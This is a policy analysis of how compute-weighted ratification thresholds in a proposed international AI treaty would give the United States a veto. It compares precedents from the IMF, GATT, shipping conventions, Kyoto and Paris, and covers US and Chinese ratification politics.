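A minimum of six worked very well once a group had chosen it, because nobody could stay out and still benefit. A minimum of three failed more than half the time. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the coalition had voted for a minimum of three.

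McEvoy and colleagues again attribute this to dislike of inequality. In the simplest version, members of a three-player coalition got 13.5 points each and the three outsiders got 23.5 each. A player might vote for a minimum of three members hoping to stay outside, then prefer everyone getting 10 points to being one of the three members.

Holding out would produce the same behaviour. The same six people met for 20 rounds, so a player who refused in one round lost 3.5 points but might persuade the others to pay in later rounds. The experiment was not designed to separate the two motives.

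A later article, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), also found that players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions that left some players out.

Comparison with other experiments also favours minimum rules. McEvoy and colleagues compare their 87.5 percent efficiency with averages of 60.5 percent for Kosfeld and colleagues and 22 percent for Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm. Players in the last of these studies, *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, had no minimum rule, and few of them formed a coalition when its members had to take full account of each other's benefits. The games differed in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole gap. Each half of the 2011 experiment also had only six groups, however many rounds they played.

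In both the Amsterdam and the 2011 experiments, the players had nearly equal weight. No player held a 72 percent share, and none could offer a reluctant player money, so the experiments are poor evidence of how large a concession the United States could win. They do more to show that people turn down deals that would benefit them when others bear less of the burden. An American demand for a large exemption could provoke that reaction even if the remaining states would gain by accepting. Governments may be more calculating than paid volunteers, but they also answer to voters who may be no more calculating than the volunteers were.

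### Whether the legal veto adds anything

A natural objection is that the United States gets its leverage from its share of compute, not from the entry-into-force clause. A treaty without that 72 percent of the world's compute would achieve little, so other states would have to win over the United States whatever the text said.

The objection is largely right about price. In the example where the others gain 50 a year for ten years, suppose a treaty's value to them is proportional to the compute it covers, so that a treaty without the United States would be worth 14 a year. If the clause let that treaty take effect, the others would pay at most 360 for American ratification, the difference between 500 and 140. With an American veto, they would get nothing unless the United States ratified, so they would pay up to 500. The chips therefore account for 360 of that maximum and the veto for 140.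 If a treaty were worthless until it covered nearly all compute, the veto would add nothing to the price.

For a small state the proportions are reversed. A threshold of 98 percent would give each 3 percent state a veto. On the same assumption, a treaty without one of these states would be worth 485 to the others, so that state could ask for only 15 if it had no veto, but almost the whole 500 if it had one. Legal vetoes matter most to states that the treaty could easily do without, which is a good reason not to set a very high threshold.

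Besides winning concessions, the United States can use its veto to keep willing states from binding each other. If China, the EU and the four others all ratify a treaty with a 67 percent compute threshold but the United States stays out, none of them is bound. China and the EU then have no duty to open their data centres to inspectors, although both have agreed to it. With a low threshold, or a condition that only counts ratifying states, inspections could have started without the United States.

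A treaty without the United States might also be worth more than 28 percent as much as the full treaty. By covering Taiwan's chip-packaging plants, it could influence how many chips reached the United States, provided Taiwan agreed to take part and the other parties could withstand American pressure. Even without that influence, the parties could train inspectors and test methods of counting chips, and the United States could join a working system later.

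The willing states could get round the veto by writing a second treaty with a lower threshold, but they would have to negotiate it, and many would need their parliaments' approval again. The veto is therefore more a delay than a permanent block, unless the risk is too urgent for them to wait.

The American veto would end once the treaty took effect, as Russia's did with Kyoto, so the United States would have to use it to win any concessions before ratifying. After that, it could still threaten to withdraw its chips from the treaty, and that threat could win concessions for as long as its share of compute stayed large.

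### What a compute-dominant state could ask for

The following demands are inferences from the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It site and from what Russia obtained. They are not a record of any American position.

- A limit on training runs above the size that American companies already use, or a base date that leaves existing American data centres alone. Russia's surplus allowances came from a choice of this kind.
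- An exemption for military and intelligence computing.
- Votes in the treaty's agency in proportion to compute, instead of the draft's one vote per party.
- Limits on what foreign inspectors may see in American data centres, to protect trade secrets.
- Treaty rules on chip sales that follow American export controls, or a promise by the other parties to buy American chips.
- Something unrelated to AI, such as lower tariffs, as Russia sought help with joining the WTO.

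The other states should prefer to offer the last of these, because concessions inside the treaty weaken it, especially when they go to the state with the most compute. An exemption for a tenth of American compute would leave 7.2 percent of the world total outside the rules, more than the EU holds in the seven-state example. A tariff cut does not weaken the treaty, but the states would have to agree on who makes it, and each would prefer that another state did.

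Under the draft, an amendment to the main text already needs every party's acceptance, so the United States would not need to ask for control over later changes.

China would resist the U.S. demand on export controls more than any other. If the treaty's entry into force required ratification by countries holding 80 percent of compute, the United States could insist on the demand and turn to other partners. With a threshold above 90 percent, it would need China's ratification and would probably have to drop the demand or compensate China for accepting it.

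## Weighted thresholds at the IMF, in the GATT, in shipping and in the Paris Agreement

A treaty that required ratifiers with more than 90 percent of the world's compute could not take effect without China, which has only a tenth. The United States has long held a similar veto over amendments to the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), because they need 85 percent of the votes and it has about a sixth.

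### The IMF's 85 percent rule

An amendment to the IMF's Articles of Agreement takes effect once three fifths of the members, currently 113, have accepted, or ratified, it and those members hold 85 percent of the votes, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. Members get most of their votes from their quotas, the sums they pay into the Fund, which depend mainly on the size and openness of their economies. In the early 2010s the United States had 421,961 votes, or 16.75 percent, while Tuvalu had 755, or 0.03 percent.

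Any member with more than 15 percent of the votes has a veto, and the United States exceeded that threshold by 1.75 percentage points. No other member comes close to it. The IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017) lists Japan with 6.16 percent and China with 6.09 percent in April 2017. Together they would have needed partners with almost 3 more points to block an amendment.

The IMF's original Articles, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large, required only four fifths of the votes to change quotas, and amendments still needed only four fifths in 1976. At that level a veto takes more than 20 percent of the votes, which the United States no longer has, so the increase to 85 percent preserved its veto. The World Bank also requires 85 percent for amendments, and the United States held 16.05 percent of the votes there in April 2026, about one point more than it needs for a veto.

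The headcount matters more at the IMF than it did under Kyoto, because three fifths of a nearly universal membership is many governments. An earlier amendment, on how the Fund may invest its money, took effect with exactly 113 acceptances, which suggests that the last small member to accept set the date.

### The 2010 reform and Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's Board of Governors agreed to double the quotas and move more than 6 percent of quota shares, mostly to emerging economies. European countries also promised to give up two seats on the Executive Board, and an amendment would make all the board's seats elected. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explained that key parts of the package needed American approval to take effect. By March 2014 the United States had still not given it. Congress authorised the reform in December 2015, and the amendment took effect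 on 26 January 2016, just over five years after the governors adopted it.

The package left the American veto intact. An IMF table from November 2010 shows the US voting share falling only from about 16.7 to 16.5 percent. The Obama administration had negotiated the reform and wanted it, but Congress was reluctant.

Congress made its approval conditional on the IMF removing an exception in its lending rules that dated from the Greek crisis of 2010. The exception allowed very large loans to a government whose debts might not be sustainable, if a default threatened to spread to other countries. The IMF's board removed it in January 2016, days before the reform took effect. IMF staff had already proposed this in 2014, so Congress may have hastened a change that was already likely.

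Congress had attached terms to IMF business before. A provision in the U.S. Code about an IMF borrowing arrangement directed the Treasury to consult congressional committees before agreeing to changes, and called for keeping the American share of the arrangement to about 20 percent. Such terms mostly bind the American government and place little burden on other members.

For other members, the delay was probably worse than the lending condition. The Fund had planned to complete its next review of quotas by January 2014, but the review had to wait until the reform took effect two years later. By 2019 the Trump administration had signalled that it wanted no change in quotas, according to *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019).

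The United States can also use its veto at the IMF to preserve that veto, because its share of votes falls only if quotas change, and quotas cannot change without American agreement. Its share of compute has no such safeguard and falls whenever other countries add chips faster. A treaty could give the United States the same protection by fixing the shares in a table that only an amendment could alter.

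### The GATT's threshold and the eight governments that went round it

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which 23 governments concluded in October 1947, fixed trade shares in a table, Annex H. Under Article XXVI, the agreement would enter into force thirty days after governments with 85 percent of the external trade listed there had accepted it. Negotiators revised the annex in 1955 and gave it two columns, the second for use once Japan had joined. The 1947 figures below come from a New Zealand parliamentary paper on Papers Past, and the later ones from the WTO's *Article XXVI*, a commentary on the clause.

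| Government | 1947 (percent) | 1955, without Japan | 1955, with Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 25.7 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| United States | 25.2 | 20.6 | 20.1 |
| Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands | 10.9 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| France | 9.4 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Canada | 7.2 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

Britain and the United States each had a veto in every version. On the 1955 figures without Japan, France and Canada together held 15.4 percent, enough to block entry into force. Including Japan, which had 2.3 percent of trade, reduced their share to exactly 15.0 percent and removed their joint veto, because the other countries then held the 85.0 percent needed.

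No government used these vetoes. Liberia accepted the GATT in 1950 and withdrew in 1953, and Haiti, with 0.1 percent of the listed trade, accepted it in 1952. No other government accepted it, so it never entered into force.

The GATT still operated, because its negotiators had prepared a way around the entry-into-force clause. According to *More GATT Negotiating History* (Santana, 2017), by May 1947 they were worried that parliaments would delay the tariff cuts. A questionnaire in June confirmed that most governments would need parliamentary approval. The negotiators therefore drew up a separate Protocol of Provisional Application, under which governments would apply the agreement from 1 January 1948 without waiting for it to enter into force.

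The protocol named eight governments: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. It would take effect only if all eight signed by 15 November 1947, so each had a veto for about two weeks. Their shares in the 1947 annex, which include colonies that the protocol did not cover at first, add up to 81.6 percent. Even if all eight had accepted the GATT itself, they would have been 3.4 points short of the threshold.

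Provisional application also suited governments better than the full agreement. They could leave on sixty days' notice, and their existing laws took precedence over Part II, which contained most of the rules on trade barriers other than tariffs. In 1949 a GATT working party let Brazil keep taxes that discriminated against imports because a 1945 law required them, according to the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*. Forty years later a panel was still considering whether the same exemption covered Norway's restrictions on imported apples and pears.

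In 1955 the members offered to let governments accept the GATT definitively while keeping the exemption for old laws. No government had taken up the offer by 1958. In a note to members, GATT (1965), the Executive Secretary called the situation "anomalous" and urged them to accept, again without success. Members discussed the situation again in 1977 and 1990. Provisional application ended on 1 January 1996, a year after the World Trade Organization replaced the GATT.

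The high threshold probably did little harm, since a threshold of 1 percent would not have been met either. Governments had no reason to take on stricter obligations when a looser version already gave them the tariff cuts. The GATT is also weak evidence that willing states can proceed without a reluctant veto state, because both veto states were among the eight that went first.

### Ship registries and tonnage

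The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, writes conventions that take effect once states with a set share of the world's merchant tonnage have joined. A ship's tonnage counts for the state whose flag it flies, wherever its owner lives. This favours states with open registries, which accept ships from foreign owners.

Panama opened its registry to foreigners in the 1920s, and American companies used it to avoid US labour costs and, on passenger ships, Prohibition. Liberia followed in 1948 with a registry that Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, helped set up. Both countries charged low fees, taxed foreign owners lightly and let them hire crews from anywhere. Many ships moved there, and small states with few shipowners of their own came to hold some of the largest shares of the world's merchant tonnage.

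Counting compute by location could have a similar effect, because countries could attract foreign-owned chips with cheap power and low taxes. Moving a data centre is harder than changing a ship's registration, so the effect would come mostly from decisions about where to build new data centres.

The Ballast Water Management Convention of February 2004 limits the spread of invasive species in the water that ships carry for stability. To take effect, it needed 30 states with 35 percent of world tonnage, and the tonnage condition delayed it. Finland's accession in September 2016 brought the total to 52 parties with 35.1441 percent (IMO 2016), and the convention took effect a year later.

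Finland had 0.14 percent of world tonnage, according to Splash247's *Finland signs Ballast Water Management Convention, will enter into force in 2017*. If both figures rest on the same fleet statistics, the other 51 parties were already within 0.01 percentage points of the threshold. Finland was the pivotal ratifier, but it could hardly have demanded concessions for joining, because almost any other state with a few ships could have met the threshold instead. With so small a margin, the choice of fleet statistics could also have decided whether the convention took effect.

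The Hong Kong Convention of May 2009, on the safe scrapping of ships, had three conditions, which the IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* lists:

- at least 15 states
- at least 40 percent of world merchant tonnage
- ship recycling capacity of at least 3 percent of the ratifying states' combined tonnage

Bangladesh and Liberia joined the convention on 26 June 2023. According to Seatrade Maritime, Bangladesh, a major shipbreaking country, met the recycling condition and Liberia met the tonnage condition. The 22 member states then held about 45.81 percent of world tonnage, so Liberia must have held more than 5.8 percent. The convention took effect two years later.

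The recycling condition gave bargaining power to countries that had little under the tonnage rule. Bangladesh has a small fleet but some of the world's busiest scrapyards. *Liberia, Bangladesh Provide Final Signatures to Bring HKC into Force* (The Maritime Executive, 2023) reported that when Bangladesh joined, the IMO thanked Norway for helping to bring it in. A compute treaty could similarly add a second weight, such as a share of chip packaging, which would make Taiwan's participation matter.

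The recycling capacity required by the third condition also rose as states joined, because it depended on the size of the ratifying fleet. When Liberia joined, that fleet grew from under 40 to 45.81 percent of world tonnage, which raised the required capacity by at least 14 percent. Each large flag state that joined early made the condition harder to meet without the shipbreaking countries.

No flag state had a veto under either convention. A single state would have needed more than 65 percent of world tonnage to block the Ballast Water Convention, and more than 60 percent to block the Hong Kong Convention. The Hong Kong Convention's 24 parties, which include Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Japan, together hold only 57.15 percent, according to the IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force*. Although the thresholds were only 35 and 40 percent, the conventions took more than twelve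 and fourteen years, respectively, to reach them.

### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement, adopted on 12 December 2015, used the same two numbers as Kyoto for its entry into force, 55 parties and 55 percent. The percentage was now of global greenhouse gas emissions, so China and India counted towards it. On the official list of shares, China had 20.1 percent, the United States 17.9, the EU's members together 12.1, Russia 7.5 and India 4.1.

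A veto required more than 45 percent, so no state had one alone. The United States and China together held 38.0 percent, too little to block the agreement, but with Russia they would have held 45.5 percent, which was just enough.

If the two largest emitters had stayed out, the other countries would have had to account for 55 of the remaining 62 percentage points and could have lost only 7. Russia would then have had a veto, as it did over Kyoto after the American exit, and so would the EU if its members acted together.

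China and the United States ratified the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016, just before a G20 summit in Hangzhou. President Obama joined without a Senate vote. The other states then had to supply only about 17 of the remaining 62 percentage points of emissions, which many combinations of governments could do. Russia could no longer become pivotal, and the agreement took effect before Russia joined in 2019.

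India joined at the beginning of October, which left the agreement slightly more than three percentage points short of its emissions threshold, according to NDTV. On 5 October the EU, seven of its members and New Zealand took the total past the threshold, as the Congressional Research Service's *Paris Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force November 4* (2016) records. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary Moniz Statement on Reaching Threshold for Paris Agreement's Entry into Force* (2016) gives the total as 72 parties and 56.75 percent of emissions. The last states to join had little bargaining power because Japan, Mexico and Saudi Arabia were also moving towards ratification.

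The Paris Agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption. Governments had expected it to take effect by 2020, according to *Paris Agreement enters into force in record time* (2016).

The joint ratification must have sped up entry into force, since it supplied more than two thirds of the required emissions in a day, but governments had other reasons to hurry. If they met the threshold by 7 October, the parties could hold their first meeting at that November's climate conference in Marrakesh, as the GHG Management Institute's *Paris Agreement Ratification Update* explained. The United States was also due to elect a president on 8 November, and the agreement barred parties from giving notice of withdrawal during its first three years in force.

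Ratifying the Paris Agreement also required little of China and the United States. Each country set its own emissions target, so neither had to win concessions on its limits. A compute treaty that stopped the largest training runs would require far more of them.

### How the cases compare

The table adds Kyoto for comparison. The years run from adoption to entry into force and include the one- and two-year waiting periods that the shipping conventions required after their conditions were met.

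| Case | Largest share (percent) | Threshold (percent) | Veto states | Years to entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF reform of 2010 | United States, 16.75 | 85 | United States | 5.1 |
| GATT, on the 1947 figures | United Kingdom, 25.7 | 85 | United Kingdom, United States | Never |
| Ballast Water Convention | Panama, under 20 | 35 | None | 13.6 |
| Hong Kong Convention | Panama or Liberia, under 20 | 40 | None | 16.1 |
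| Paris Agreement | China, 20.1 | 55 | None | 0.9 |
| Kyoto Protocol | United States, 36.1 | 55 | None at first; Russia and the EU from 2001 | 7.2 |

Six cases are too few to show that a veto slows a treaty down, and these six show no such pattern. Neither the fastest treaty to take effect nor the two slowest had a veto state. What governments had to give up, and whether they could get the benefits without ratifying, seem to explain the differences in speed better than the thresholds do.

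Negotiators also knew each country's share when they chose the thresholds, and at the IMF they seem to have chosen 85 percent to keep the American veto. Treaties with different thresholds therefore also differ in what their strongest members wanted, and comparing their entry dates cannot separate the effect of the threshold from the effect of those members' aims.

No state held more than half of the weight in any of the six cases, so they don't show what happens when one state can meet a threshold of 50 or 67 percent alone. The IMF veto is the closest precedent for an American veto based on compute share, but the United States needed members with another 68 percent of the votes to pass anything at the IMF.

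American domestic politics contributed more to the delays than the table shows. The GATT was supposed to be a stopgap until an International Trade Organization took over, but that organization never came into existence because Congress did not approve its charter. Congress also held up the IMF reform, and the Senate opposed Kyoto. In all three cases the executive branch had already agreed to the text. The Paris Agreement, which a president could accept on his own authority, took effect in under a year.

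## Who within the United States would hold the veto

A state's veto over a treaty belongs to whoever inside that state can stop its ratification. In the United States, the president and a minority of the Senate can each do that. The Senate gives or refuses consent but does not itself ratify treaties, according to the American Society of International Law's guide *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. The president decides whether to negotiate, whether to send the text to the Senate, and whether to ratify once the Senate has consented.

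The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. If all 100 attend, 67 must vote in favour, so 34 can block it. If 90 attend, 31 can block it.

At a compute-weighted threshold of 50 or 67 percent, all the power over the compute condition belongs to the people who decide American ratification. The Shapley-Shubik index measures each person's share by how often they are pivotal when the president and 100 senators join in random order. The president is pivotal when at least 67 senators come before him, which happens in 34 of 101 positions, so he has 33.7 percent of the power and each senator has 0.66 percent. China has none, so on this measure a single senator has more influence over the treaty's entry into force than the Chinese government. Senators vote largely by party, however, so the figure for a single senator is not very informative.

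### The routes to ratification

International law treats any binding agreement between states as a treaty, but the United States sends only some of its agreements to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. Most American agreements are executive agreements, which avoid that vote. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a report for Congress, cites estimates that they make up more than 90 percent of the total.

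| Route | Who must agree | Who can block, besides the president |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | 34 senators |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and both houses, through an ordinary law | 41 senators, or 218 members of the House |
| Agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Nobody directly |

The figure of 41 comes from the filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 Senate votes to overcome on most bills. Going through both houses therefore takes seven fewer Senate votes than the two-thirds needed for a treaty, but it gives the House a veto.

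The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement through a vote of both houses of Congress. No court has held that this route can always replace a treaty. When opponents challenged the agreement, an appeals court declined to decide, calling the choice between the two routes a political question.

The larger obstacle for an AI treaty is the Senate's own view of its role. Mulligan notes that when the Senate consented to several arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American arms only as treaties. Federal law also allows such limits through an act of Congress, and both houses approved President Nixon's 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear weapons. Senators who regarded a cap on AI training as arms control could still insist on the two-thirds vote, and they would have a good argument if the treaty covered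 military computing.

The president's own authority is strongest where the Constitution gives him sole power, as in recognising foreign governments. The Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement partly on the argument that existing law let it carry out the commitments. A president could probably make a similar argument about chip sales, which the government already controls, but existing law probably does not let him forbid a company to train a large model. An agreement made on the president's authority alone is also easy for a successor to leave. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

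By any of these routes, restricting private companies would almost certainly require legislation. Many treaty provisions bind the United States internationally but have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and Congress passed the law that applied it to companies in October 1998. Under a compute-weighted threshold, American ratification would add 72 percent to the total even if no such law existed. A treaty could then enter into force before American companies had any enforceable duty to obey it, so other governments might want Congress to pass the law before they ratified.

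### Two treaties that failed in Washington

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. It opposed any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for industrialised countries without also setting them for developing countries in the same period.

The resolution had no legal force. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 anyway but never submitted it, so the Senate stopped American ratification without voting on the treaty. The 95 votes overstate the opposition, because supporters of climate action such as John Kerry also voted for the resolution. But Clinton needed 67 votes and had no realistic way of getting them.

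The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did reach a vote. Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held it in committee for two years. He wanted Clinton to submit other agreements first, including the Kyoto Protocol, which Helms opposed.

In autumn 1999, Republican leaders suddenly scheduled a vote on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Sixty-two senators asked for a postponement, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, and a few opponents refused. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present". Supporters were 19 votes short of the 67 needed for approval.

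The test-ban treaty can enter into force only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors. Each of them has a veto, so the Senate's vote against ratification blocked the treaty for every country that had joined. At the end of 2023, the treaty still lacked ratifications from nine of the 44: the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia had ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. A treaty can lose states that have already ratified while it waits for a state with a veto.

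### Whether a difficult Senate helps American negotiators

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that a reluctant legislature can strengthen a government abroad. He described negotiation as a two-level game, in which a government bargains with other states and then has to win approval at home. A government's "win-set" is the range of agreements that would be approved at home, and a deal is possible only where the two sides' win-sets overlap. A government with a small win-set can reject many offers as impossible to ratify, which moves the deal in its favour.

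Suppose states are negotiating over what share of American data centres foreign inspectors may enter. The other states need at least 40 percent, and the president would accept up to 80. If the Senate would too, the result can be anywhere from 40 to 80. If the Senate's limit is 50, the others can get at most 50. If its limit is 30, there is no treaty, although the president and the other states could have agreed. Putnam saw both effects in the American system, which strengthens the country's negotiators but leaves less room for cooperation.

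His example is the Panama Canal. While negotiating the 1977 treaties that promised the canal to Panama, American officials repeatedly warned that the text had to satisfy 67 senators. The Senate approved each treaty in 1978 by 68 votes to 32. The warnings were justified, but that doesn't show that Panama would have won better terms without them.

The Senate can also set terms directly, by attaching conditions that the president must accept to ratify a treaty. It attached 28 to the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of which barred samples that inspectors collected in the United States from being sent to foreign laboratories. An AI treaty would probably attract similar conditions on what inspectors could copy from American data centres.

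Kyoto is evidence against Putnam's argument, because American negotiators had a 95–0 Senate vote behind them and still failed to get commitments from developing countries. But American warnings about the Senate should have more influence in negotiations over a treaty with a threshold of 50 percent or more of compute, because that treaty, unlike Kyoto, could not enter into force without the United States.

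The broader evidence is also mostly unfavourable. McLean and Stone found that expected trouble with ratification did not improve a country's terms under Kyoto. In the case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), which Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, governments seldom tied their own hands on purpose and rarely gained by it.

If the Senate is the real obstacle, a treaty has to satisfy the senator who would cast the sixty-seventh vote. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority from January 2027, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). Even if all 56 supported an AI treaty, it would need 11 Republicans, and the eleventh could demand concessions much as a pivotal ratifier can.

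A treaty with a threshold of 50 or 67 percent could bind the United States before China joined, which is close to what the Senate objected to in the 1997 Byrd-Hagel resolution. That objection suggests senators might make their consent conditional on Chinese ratification. China would then have a veto in practice, even though the treaty's entry-into-force clause gave it none.

Such a condition might not satisfy every sceptic. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American fear of losing to China depends more on perceived threats than on measured capabilities. Nobody she spoke to in Washington could say how large a lead would make a slowdown acceptable. A treaty that bound China would ease that fear more than a slowdown by American companies alone, if senators trusted the inspections.

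### The American position at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, the Trump administration had accepted no binding limit on AI development. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

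At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). "SI", short for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI. The next day he announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he has in mind an arrangement with China alone that leaves American companies free.

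Trump also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he carried this out, the American share of compute, counted by location, would rise. If that share passed 80 percent, the United States could meet an 80 percent threshold alone.

China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. At the summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which match closely except for the dialogue's name. It is the Super Intelligence Dialogue in the American account and the AI Dialogue in the Chinese one.

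Both accounts included a promise of another exchange by the end of November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI.

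VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the meeting. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Mulligan would class such a promise as a non-binding commitment, which may carry moral and political weight but creates no legal duty. It would not count as a ratification under any threshold.

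### Positions in Congress

The most restrictive proposal in Congress is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 23 September. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process existed (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

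After the midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban without waiting for 2027. On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that his speech followed an announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company was halting development of its most advanced models. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

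Democrats won both chambers but do not have enough votes to pass a ban on their own. *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that they will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. They would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. It is also unclear how many Democrats would vote for a ban.

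Congress could not create a treaty by overriding a presidential veto. It can restrict American companies by law, but only the president can negotiate with other governments and ratify an agreement. The American veto over a treaty therefore belongs first to Trump, until his term ends in January 2029. A successor who wanted a treaty would still need the Senate's consent.

### How China ratifies

China's position matters most at thresholds above 90 percent, where it gains a veto. Xi's public statements are friendlier to controls than Trump's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency, reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Xi has also called for open-source AI and more help for developing countries. None of these statements commits China to limiting its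 compute.

Formally, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members, decides by simple majority whether to ratify major treaties. The president, currently Xi, then ratifies those it approves. The Communist Party leadership controls the process, so it effectively holds the Chinese veto. It can also choose when to ratify, as when the Standing Committee approved the Paris Agreement on the same day as the joint ratification with the United States.

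Chinese leaders can hardly claim that an independent legislature constrains them, but they can use the legislature's procedures to delay ratification. China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, and its government has since said that it has not ratified because the legislature is still considering the text. Many observers think China is really waiting for the United States. If an AI treaty needed both countries to ratify it, each could wait for the other in the same way.

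## Rules that reduce one state's veto and what they cost

If a treaty's entry into force depends on unadjusted shares of compute, an American president or 34 senators can keep it from taking effect for any state. To avoid this, drafters can lower the threshold, count compute differently, or add another way for the treaty to take effect. The test for whether a state has a veto is the same however the clause defines weight.

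### A threshold the others can meet alone

In the seven-state example, the six parties other than the United States together hold 28 percent of compute, so a threshold of 28 percent or less removes the American veto. At 28 percent, all six would have to join if the United States refused, so a state with 3 percent could then block the treaty. Only a threshold of 18 percent or less would let the treaty enter into force if both the United States and any one of the six, including China, refused.

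With an 18 percent threshold, the EU and the four small states could bring the treaty into force while 82 percent of the world's compute remained outside it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft that relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, argues that risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion. The draft makes this point to explain why inspectors must track down old chips as well as new ones, but it also applies to chips in states that never join. If the world has about 22 million H100-equivalents, an 18 percent threshold could leave 18 million outside the treaty, compared with at most 4.4 million under an 80 percent threshold.

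A low threshold also makes it riskier to ratify early, because the treaty can enter into force without a state's main rivals. If China, the EU and one small state ratified, the treaty would bind them while American companies went on training larger models. China would do better to wait for the United States, so the treaty could stall under the lower threshold too.

### Shrinking the largest weight

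Drafters could keep a high threshold and cap each state's weight. If the cap were 25 points, the United States would drop from 72 to 25, the six others would keep their combined 28, and the total would be 53. The six would then hold 52.8 percent of the weight, so the United States would still have a veto at any threshold above that, including 67 and 80 percent.

At 50 percent the United States loses its veto, but the six other parties exceed the threshold by only 1.5 points, so if the United States stays out, any one of them can block the treaty. Removing the American veto would take a cap of just under 14 points at a 67 percent threshold and 6 points at 80 percent. The 6-point cap would make the United States, China and the EU count equally.

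The cap of 25 is more useful for its effect on the other states. With a 67 percent threshold, the United States could no longer bring the treaty into force alone. It would need another 10.5 points, from China and one other party, the EU and two small states, or all four small states. China's Banzhaf index would rise from zero to about 20 percent. The treaty would also cover at least 84 percent of actual compute when it took effect, because the United States would still have to ratify it.

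Square-root weights shrink large shares more gradually. Lionel Penrose proposed them for nations of different sizes. In a country where n people vote by coin toss, the chance that one person's vote decides the result is roughly √(2/(πn)). Each voter in a country with four times as many voters has half that chance, so Penrose would give the larger country's representative twice the weight to make up for it.

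That argument is about people voting, so for compute the square root is only a compromise between counting chips and counting states. The weights in the example become 8.5 for the United States, 3.2 for China, 2.4 for the EU and 1.7 for each small state, a total of 21.0. The United States has 40.4 percent of the weight and a veto at any threshold above 59.6 percent.

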